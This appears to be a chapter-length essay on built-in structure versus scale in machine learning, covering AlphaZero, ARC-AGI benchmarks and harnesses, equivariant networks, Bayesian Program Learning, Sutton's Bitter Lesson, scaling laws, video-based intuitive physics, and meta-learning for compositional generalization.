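DeepMind had called this mastering Go "without human knowledge". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that people who understood the problem had built in the tree search, the rules and the repeated filters of the networks, and that the programs didn't discover any of these from data. Marcus took the programs' success as support for building in structure, and wanted researchers to ask openly which structure a learner needs.

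One reply is that rules and search are very different from knowledge of how to play well. Tree search works for many games and includes no strategy specific to any of them. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, strengthened this reply by removing most of the rules. For each move, it learned to predict the consequences it needed for planning, and it equaled AlphaZero at chess and Go. But its designers still supplied the search. Marcus is right that these programs are not blank slates, but what they started with is very unlike an infant's expectations about objects and agents.

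A Go program can be superhuman and still badly misplay some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late, although amateurs can easily see the danger. The attacking program loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, which were training KataGo on such positions, repeating the cycle of attack and retraining, and using a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The defenses stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat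 all three.

### Puzzles built on core knowledge

Good performance in a familiar game can come from any amount of practice. To measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill instead, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

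The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the history of the ARC puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20 percent by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5 percent by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. Language models that worked through long chains of reasoning then did far better than models that answered at once. In March 2025, the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

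High scores on these sets are no longer good evidence that a model can handle something new. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

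A correct answer may also rest on the wrong rule. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to recolor the largest shape, but the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example. A solver that recolors the leftmost shape will be right whenever that shape is also the largest in the new grid. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) by asking models to state their rule as well as fill in the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each test one concept, such as "inside" or "above". With grids written as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended concept less often than people's and relied more on superficial patterns.

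When the grids were shown as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to carry it out. Accuracy therefore underrated the models on pictures, although it had overrated them in the other format. A stated rule doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, and newer models have replaced those in the study. Still, the study shows why a score should come with a check on the rule behind it, especially if people will rely on the system in new conditions.

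### Games without instructions

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers allowed objects, simple physics, geometry and things that act with a purpose, but no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rejected pairs of games as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the first level by luck.

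Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

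When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, sends back its chosen action, and determines what the model can remember. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a running summary instead of deleting old moves, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

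ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker to preserve hidden reasoning and summarize long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result, so memory seems to account for much of the difference between the harnesses.

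The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

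Astra's notes are also relevant to the dispute over model building. Astra recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained, in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note gives the turn and the player's coordinates, and records that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Under the Standard harness, a model has few other ways to carry its conclusions forward, so Astra probably relied on these notes. They resemble the descriptions that EMPA builds, but OpenAI did not have to supply a language for describing games.

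This is strong evidence against the idea that engineers must write core knowledge into a machine before it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, though Astra may have absorbed similar expectations from human text. The result does not settle how much experience a learner needs overall, because the action count starts only when the game does. The reviewer's objection about Frostbite now applies to the machine, which starts each new game with far more training than any person has had. How much of that training involved similar puzzle games is not public. ARC Prize also notes that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, so an action that works once will work again in the same situation. EMPA relied on the same regularity, which people often have to learn without.

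## Building structure in, and the case for scale

EMPA started with a language for describing games, whereas Astra relied on enormous amounts of training. Engineers in many fields face a similar choice between building an assumption into a learner and using more data and computing power instead.

### One filter for the whole picture

Convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, is the most familiar built-in assumption. Suppose a layer takes a 6-by-6-pixel image and computes 16 numbers, one for each position where a 3-by-3 window fits. If every output has its own weight for every pixel, the layer has 36 × 16 = 576 weights. If each output uses only the nine pixels in its window, the layer has 9 × 16 = 144. Convolution also uses the same nine weights in every window, so the layer has just nine.

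The layer is built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. It also treats every position alike, so if an edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter's response does too. Mathematicians call this equivariance. The layer with 576 weights could learn to behave the same way, but it would need examples of edges in many positions.

Whole networks have this property only approximately, even when engineers build it into the layers. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined hundreds of trained image networks and linked many of the failures to aliasing, a distortion that occurs when a layer represents fine detail on too coarse a grid. Vision transformers were not designed to be equivariant, but after training they were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, so training can supply the property without engineers building it in.

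### Rotating a molecule

Chemists use networks to replace slow quantum calculations. From the positions of the atoms in a molecule, the network predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. If someone rotates the molecule, the energy has to stay the same and the forces have to rotate with it. For positions *x* and any rotation *R*, this means

E(*Rx*) = E(*x*) and F(*Rx*) = *R* F(*x*).

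A designer can guarantee this for two atoms by having the network learn only how the strength of the force depends on distance, and pointing the force along the line between them. Suppose atom B is at (3, 4) relative to atom A, 5 units away, and the network predicts a repulsion of 10 at that distance. The force on B is 10 × (3/5, 4/5) = (6, 8). After a quarter turn, B is at (−4, 3), still 5 units away, and the force is (−8, 6), which is the original force rotated by the same amount. The network gets this right without training on a rotated pair. For real molecules, designers also use angles, or have the network pass vectors and more complex directional quantities from layer to layer.

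Engineers can instead train an unconstrained network on rotated copies of each molecule, a method called data augmentation. The network can then learn the symmetry approximately, but this takes more computation.

### Characters as pen strokes

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) has much more specific knowledge built in. This is the character-learning program that Botvinick and colleagues said depended on its designers' experience of writing. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). BPL represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the pieces of each stroke, and where each stroke begins. A stroke can begin at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independently of it.

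BPL first estimates a prior from recordings of people drawing characters from 30 alphabets. The prior describes how many strokes characters usually have, which pieces are common, how strokes tend to join, and how much drawings of the same character vary.

Suppose BPL then gets one picture of an unfamiliar character that looks like a capital T. It thins the ink to a line and traces possible pen paths along it. One path has two strokes, the bar and then a stem that starts partway along it. Another has separate strokes for the left half of the bar, the right half and the stem. Both reproduce the picture, so the pixels alone are not enough to determine which is right.

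BPL scores each path by multiplying three probabilities: that a character would have these strokes and relations, that someone would draw them in this particular way, and that the result would be these pixels. Suppose the two-stroke character has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the three-stroke one 1 in 1,000,000. If the other probabilities are equal, the two-stroke path is 100 times as probable. BPL keeps the few paths with the highest scores.

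To recognize the character again, BPL estimates how probable a new picture would be if someone had drawn it with the same strokes. A longer or more slanted stem lowers the probability only a little, because people's drawings often vary in these ways, but a stem that begins at the end of the bar lowers it a lot.

In the main test, BPL saw one example of each of 20 new characters and had to match another drawing to one of them. It was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 13.5 percent for a convolutional network. When the two models had only five alphabets to learn from beforehand, BPL's error rose to about 4.2 percent and the network's to about 23 percent. People who tried to tell BPL's drawings from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

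Neural networks soon caught up at recognition. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) reported a 1.5 percent error for a network that learned from pixels alone, though with an enlarged training set. A network therefore doesn't need strokes to recognize new characters as accurately as people do. BPL's results with five alphabets are better evidence for the data-efficiency claim, although BPL also learned from pen movements, which the convolutional network didn't receive.

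The Characters Challenge, which Lake and colleagues set in their article, called for a single system that could recognize characters, draw new examples of them, divide them into parts, and invent new ones, including some in the style of a given alphabet. In a 2019 progress report, BPL's designers found that researchers had made much more progress on recognition than on the other tasks. Reuben Feinman and Lake later built a system that handled four tasks. It used neural networks to learn how strokes go together, but still relied on strokes and a built-in procedure for turning them into ink. In 2023, Victor Boutin and colleagues reported that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, had begun to close the gap with people at drawing variations on a single sketch, though people's drawings were still more original and recognizable.

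### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, thinks that building in human knowledge is usually a mistake. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases this on 70 years of AI research. His argument has five premises:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a field into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
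3. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which are general methods that can use more and more computation.
5. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let the machine discover structure for itself. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Programs using search and self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton's list of things to leave out includes space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, so it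 covers both the rotational symmetry of molecules and much of the structure Lake and colleagues ask for.

The history is striking, but Sutton chose fields in which general methods had already won, and a fair test would also include fields where they had not.

Successful general systems also contain a lot of designed structure. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, and Marcus made a similar point about AlphaZero. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, adds that larger datasets and faster hardware would have achieved little without some conceptual work. Researchers had to realize that they could recast writing text, generating images and playing games as problems in which a program compares its guesses with a target and corrects them. Calling such structure generic doesn't justify Sutton's advice, because he explicitly advises against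 building in symmetries, and rotational symmetry is generic too.

The fifth premise is a forecast. If computation stops getting cheaper, a general method that needs a thousand times more of it may never become affordable. Such a method also needs data, which computation can't always generate. A chess program can produce unlimited games by playing itself, but a medical program can't get data on new patients this way.

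Sutton accepts that human knowledge and general methods need not conflict in principle, but says they do in practice because researchers who spend time on one are not spending it on the other. This claim is about how researchers use their time, so it could be true even where built-in structure improves a program.

### Head starts and slopes

The dispute is easier to settle if we measure how fast each method's error falls as it gets more computation. In many fields, the error roughly follows a scaling law of the form

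error = A × C^(−a),

where C is compute, the amount of computation used in training. A is the error at one unit of compute, and a larger exponent *a* means the error falls faster. The table gives an invented example.

| Compute | Structured method, 2C^(−0.10) | General method, 4C^(−0.10) | General method, 4C^(−0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
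| 1,073,741,824 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If both exponents are 0.10, the general method always needs 1,024 times as much compute to reach the same error, because 1,024^0.10 = 2. If the general method's exponent is 0.15 instead, it catches up at about a million units of compute and has lower error beyond that.

Cheaper computation is therefore not enough to make Sutton right. Suppose its price halves every two years. After 20 years, the general method in the third column can match the structured method's current result on the same budget. But the structured method also becomes cheaper to run, so it is still just as far ahead. For the general method to win, it needs a steeper slope, or the structured method has to level off, as Sutton predicts in his third premise. A structured method might level off if one of its assumptions is slightly false and causes errors that more compute can't remove.

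### What happens at larger scale

Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, seemed to show such a crossover. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues found in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that these models did worse than convolutional networks when pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection, but better when pretrained on about 300 million pictures.

A later comparison weakens this evidence for Sutton. Smith, Brock and colleagues, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures and found that they performed about as well as vision transformers with similar compute budgets. The earlier crossover may have had more to do with those particular networks, or how researchers trained them, than with convolution. Vision transformers also share some weights across the picture, since they process every patch in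 the same way.

With molecules, built-in structure made the scaling slope steeper. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. The last column of the table is calculated from their scaling exponents.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent for compute | Increase in compute that halves the error |
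|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN variant | Passes vectors between layers | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Passes more complex directional quantities | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The networks with built-in symmetry use operations that take more computation, but their advantage also grew when the researchers measured training time on identical hardware. Teaching an unconstrained network the symmetry did not have the same effect. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained one on each molecule plus five rotated copies, its exponent for compute stayed the same, and each training step needed about six times as much computation.

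This is strong evidence against the view that a network's design only gives it a head start. But the experiments were small by industry standards, with each model limited to what fit on one graphics processor, and the four designs differed in more than their treatment of rotation. GemNet-OC, for example, considers up to four atoms together. In a more controlled comparison within eSEN, allowing more complex directional quantities also improved the exponent. The researchers did not test ordinary transformers, which had been unstable in training.

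*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a problem about interacting solid bodies. With data augmentation and enough training, those without it matched the data efficiency of those with it. However, the transformers with built-in symmetry performed better at every compute budget tested.

Rotational symmetry is an unusually good assumption because it holds exactly for the energy of an isolated molecule. Human concepts such as "object" are much less precise. The molecule results show that the right structure can become more valuable at scale, but we can't infer from them whether the same is true of an infant's expectations.

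People now give large language models tables, graphs and measurements that specialized networks used to handle. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data and found no evidence that language models have generally replaced the specialized designs. Language models do well with tables when there are only a handful of labeled examples, but older methods overtake them as labels accumulate. When researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems, the systems did as well or better in most comparisons on 13 datasets, with far fewer weights.

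In other cases, engineers had moved the structure elsewhere. Some protein models add symbols for a protein's three-dimensional shape to the vocabulary of a language model. Rezaee describes this as relocating specialization rather than eliminating it. He selected the papers by himself, and many of the studies compare models at a fixed size, so the review is better evidence about existing systems than about the future effects of scale. The review also includes TabPFN, a network for tables, which is a counterexample to the need for a specialized design because it gets its bias mainly from training on a huge variety of artificial problems.

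With text, the tuned activation functions in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* helped more when the task was narrower. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points for networks each trained on a single type of math question, but by only 1.3 points for a network trained on all types. The advantage persisted with somewhat more data and deeper networks, though these networks were still small. Here too, the biases came from gradient descent rather than hand-coding, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

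### Can a network learn physics from video?

The scaling comparisons concern structure that engineers can write as equations. Infants' expectations about objects are harder to specify, so researchers have tried to train networks to learn them from video. The best-known attempt uses Meta's V-JEPA, which is trained to predict hidden regions of videos. It predicts a representation of those regions rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

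In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. They used pairs of videos that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out again in only one. They counted V-JEPA as correct on a pair if its predictions were further off for the impossible video.

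V-JEPA got 98 percent of pairs right on the IntPhys test, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a network that predicted pixels scored close to that, as did two language models that accept video. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos, replayed many times, still scored above 70 percent on each property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of this kind of network, concluded that a machine can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

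However, while V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, it was close to chance on solidity and collisions. The researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score for each property, so the figures show its best performance. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a score of only 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, using a different procedure.

Later networks also struggled with IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras and changing light. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 50 to 54 percent for four video networks, compared with 96 percent for people. One network had trained on data that included more than a million hours of video, and two on 472 hours from children's head-mounted cameras. Neither more video nor video closer to what a child sees made much difference.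 Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need to act on the world, though their experiment did not test this.

Prediction error may not measure surprise at impossible events. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, created scenes in which a ball falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling further only with the opening. In both settings, V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. It would therefore have seemed to understand that unsupported objects fall if tested only with the opening, but to expect balls to pass through solid surfaces if tested only with the platform.

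The overall error can also hide where the network went wrong. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error both over the whole picture and at the time and place of the impossible event. Partway through training on children's head-camera video, one V-JEPA model got 66 of 150 pairs right overall, but in 19 of those 66 it was wrong at the impossible event itself. Overall and local results agreed more often by the end of training.

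Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the network's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or without it. One version's prediction favored the ball in 92 percent of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. A weak trace of the ball remained, and the same version kept it for about 1.1 seconds when the researchers hid much more of the picture, as in its original training.

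After just 3,000 more training steps, on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box, the network predicted the ball every time the box reopened, up from 5 percent of the time. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. But training without boxes also raised the score, so a high IntPhys score doesn't show that a network expects things to stay in their containers. In a separate experiment, the network learned to keep track of moving objects for over a second after further training on ordinary video with suitably chosen parts hidden.

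So predicting video teaches a network some regularities about objects, but V-JEPA's high score on IntPhys was not good evidence that it understands physics as infants do. Its failures also don't show that such an understanding has to be built in, because Xie and Alanwar added part of it through training alone. However, they had to know what was missing and, for the boxes, design scenes to teach it.

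### Who still believes in scale

Some of the best-known critics of scaling up language models, including Sutton, also want machines to learn most of their structure. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Rothschild quotes, Sutton said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Supervised learning means learning from examples with the right answers attached. In the same interview, he argued that language models combine massive computation with a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

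LeCun objects to how language models are designed and what they learn from. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer. His company, AMI Labs, is working on networks that predict the consequences of actions, in the tradition of V-JEPA. He wants to design how the parts of a system fit together and what they predict, but he leaves concepts such as "object" for the network to learn.

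Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped show the power of scale, described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said this in an interview with Patel, where he also argued that current models generalize much worse than people, which is close to Lake and colleagues' original complaint.

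OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended scaling in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". According to Transformer's article, there is also little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

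Even if Altman is right about predictable gains, the case for better inductive biases could still be strong. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, each halving of the error takes 1,024 times as much compute as the last, compared with about 100 times at 0.15.

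## Learning structure by practicing many tasks

Meta-learning changes a network's inductive bias by training it on many small learning problems, and the bias carries over to new problems. It doesn't require redesigning the network or giving it vastly more data of the same kind.

### Two forms of meta-learning

Ordinary training fits one function to one dataset. Meta-learning uses many datasets, each with a few examples to learn from and separate test items. Training improves the network's answers on the test items, so the network practices generalizing from the examples as well as fitting them.

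Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with tasks in which a network has to work out an unfamiliar category of pictures. Suppose the examples show that a red circle belongs and a blue square doesn't, so the category could be circles or red things. The network is then tested on a blue circle and a red square. If the correct answer always matches the red circle in shape, the network will acquire a shape bias after enough such tasks. Swapping the test answers in every task will produce a color bias from the same pictures.

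One form of meta-learning stores such a bias in a network's starting weights. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, and each task has one example, with an input of 1 and an answer of 9, 10 or 11. Suppose also that one step of gradient descent moves *w* halfway to the answer. If the answer is 11, a network that starts at 0 gets only to 5.5, while one that starts at 10 gets to 10.5. Meta-learning on these tasks would therefore produce a starting weight of 10. The starting weight works somewhat like a prior, because a little training is enough to reach solutions near it but not solutions far away.

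In the other form, the weights stay fixed after practice, and the network receives the examples as part of its input. It computes f(x, D), where D is the set of examples and x is the new item. In the picture task, D would contain the red circle and the blue square with their labels, and x might be the blue circle. With the same weights, a different D can change the answer.

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, the model can translate it. Griffiths and colleagues regard in-context learning as a form of meta-learning. Ordinary text contains many practice tasks, so nobody has to design them. For example, an article may introduce an abbreviation and then keep using it, so a network that learns its meaning from the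 first mention will predict later mentions better.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Of the kinds of structure that meta-learning might produce, researchers have tested compositionality most thoroughly. Ordinary training failed to produce it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which tested recurrent networks, then the standard choice for translation. The paper introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, such as "walk twice", that a network has to translate into sequences of actions.

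When the researchers trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the rest right. They then held back every command that combined "jump" with other words. The training data still included "jump" by itself, and "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but the best network got only 1.2 percent of the "jump" combinations right.

The training data fit both the rule that "jump" combines like "walk" and the rule that "jump" always stands alone. Nothing in the networks favored the first rule. Their internal representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", but their representation of "jump" was not similar to that of any other command. Adding 8 "jump" combinations to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 percent. The networks needed many examples to learn how to combine "jump" with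 other words, which most people would probably infer from one example.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Loula and the same researchers, therefore tested new combinations of words that the networks had already seen combined with other words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably better but still not systematically. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their mistakes were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

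Lake and Baroni had suggested meta-learning as a possible remedy, and six years later they tried it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They first tested 25 people on an invented language. Participants studied 14 phrases paired with rows of colored circles that showed their meanings, then translated 10 new phrases. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words acted on their neighbors, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" reversed the order of the parts around it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. The answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" was therefore blue, green, red, green.

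The researchers then trained a small transformer on 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. In each task, the network read the examples and a new phrase. Without changing its weights, they then tested it on the task given to people, whose rules it had never practiced. The table compares people's answers with answers drawn at random from the network's probabilities.

| | People (%) | Network (%) |
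|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| The same, for answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

These results come from the most systematic of ten training runs. When this network always gave its most probable answer, it followed the rules on every phrase. An ordinary network with the same basic design, trained only on the 14 examples, got every phrase wrong in all ten runs.

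The resemblance between the network's errors and people's is less impressive, because the researchers trained the network to make those errors. In 20 percent of cases, a rate chosen to match people's accuracy, they replaced the correct answer in a practice task with a typical human mistake, such as translating word by word. When they added the same mistakes to a hand-written symbolic model, it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The experiment shows that a standard network can combine systematic rules with human-like mistakes, but it doesn't explain why people make those mistakes.

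Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN. They shuffled the meanings of the words between practice tasks, so that "jump" might mean "walk" in one task and "look" in the next. This forced the network to work out the meanings from each task's examples. Its error rate on the held-back "jump" commands was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for the same kind of network without meta-learning. But it failed on every command that required a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

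Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if its phrases are new. People can also fail at tasks unlike any they know, so this limit alone doesn't distinguish networks from people. But the network failed on every longer sequence, which is hard to reconcile with having learned the rules. This gives some support to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, which denies that networks have human-like systematic compositionality.

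### Transferring a prior into a network

Lake and Baroni designed the rules for their practice tasks but did not try to give the network a particular prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) set out to do that in three steps.

The researchers first defined a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, a rule might require an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B. The prior gave higher probabilities to languages with shorter descriptions. The researchers then sampled languages from this prior and used them as practice tasks for a recurrent network.

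In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on some strings from one language and tested it on others. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that the next copy would learn this kind of language more easily.

They tested the network on 56 formal languages, using 1 to 10,000 example strings for each. The network learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian program that used explicit rules. A network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to do equally well. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took five minutes at most.

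The network was also fast enough to learn from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, which the Bayesian program could not feasibly do. But the prior made little difference with that much English. In a 2023 preprint of the article, McCoy and Griffiths reported a perplexity of 19.67 with the meta-learned starting weights and 19.75 without them. The benefit was larger with less data. Small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the meta-learned weights and 57.4 without them. These weights also helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which makes sense because repetition was one of the building blocks of the formal languages.

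*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network has no Bayesian prior. A prior assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and keeps counting against the unlikely ones throughout learning, whereas starting weights are a single point that training can move away from. With 10 or 100 examples, McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through them. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network fitted its examples more closely but did worse on new strings, especially in languages with many possible strings.

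They also object that the original test considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which would have been in the training data. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test. But it ended strings correctly only up to 38 As, and beyond that it stopped too early. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works for any number.

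The objection about what counts as a prior matters less here, since starting weights that favor some generalizations over others are still an inductive bias. The counting failure is more serious because it suggests that the network didn't acquire the bias toward short rules that McCoy and Griffiths specified. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that practice on a single formal language could help as much as practice on 5,000, provided that the language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. Their explanation is that practice gives a network reusable parts rather than a general preference for simplicity.

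### Which picture is the odd one out?

Lake and Baroni's network practiced on rules, but people also have to learn new visual categories. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* whether practice at learning categories makes a network's similarity judgments more like people's.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 7,251 features in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and turned each feature into a task. One feature might respond to fabric items and another to small animals. A transformer was given sequences of 120 pictures and had to predict which ones matched the feature, with feedback after each. It received the pictures as numbers from an existing image network and could learn a new way to combine those numbers. The researchers then discarded the rest of the transformer and tested only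 the recombined numbers.

The main test used about 4.7 million human judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. A network's choice is the picture left over when the two most similar ones are paired. For all four image networks, the recombined numbers predicted people's choices better than the original ones did. They also predicted activity in higher-level visual areas of the brain better, though the scans came from only three people. When the researchers modeled how people learned which pictures would earn a reward, the recombined numbers improved the model for two of the four networks.

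A comparison model trained on the same tasks but had a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer which task it was doing. It matched human judgments less well in most comparisons. This is good evidence that practice at learning adds something beyond exposure to the categories.

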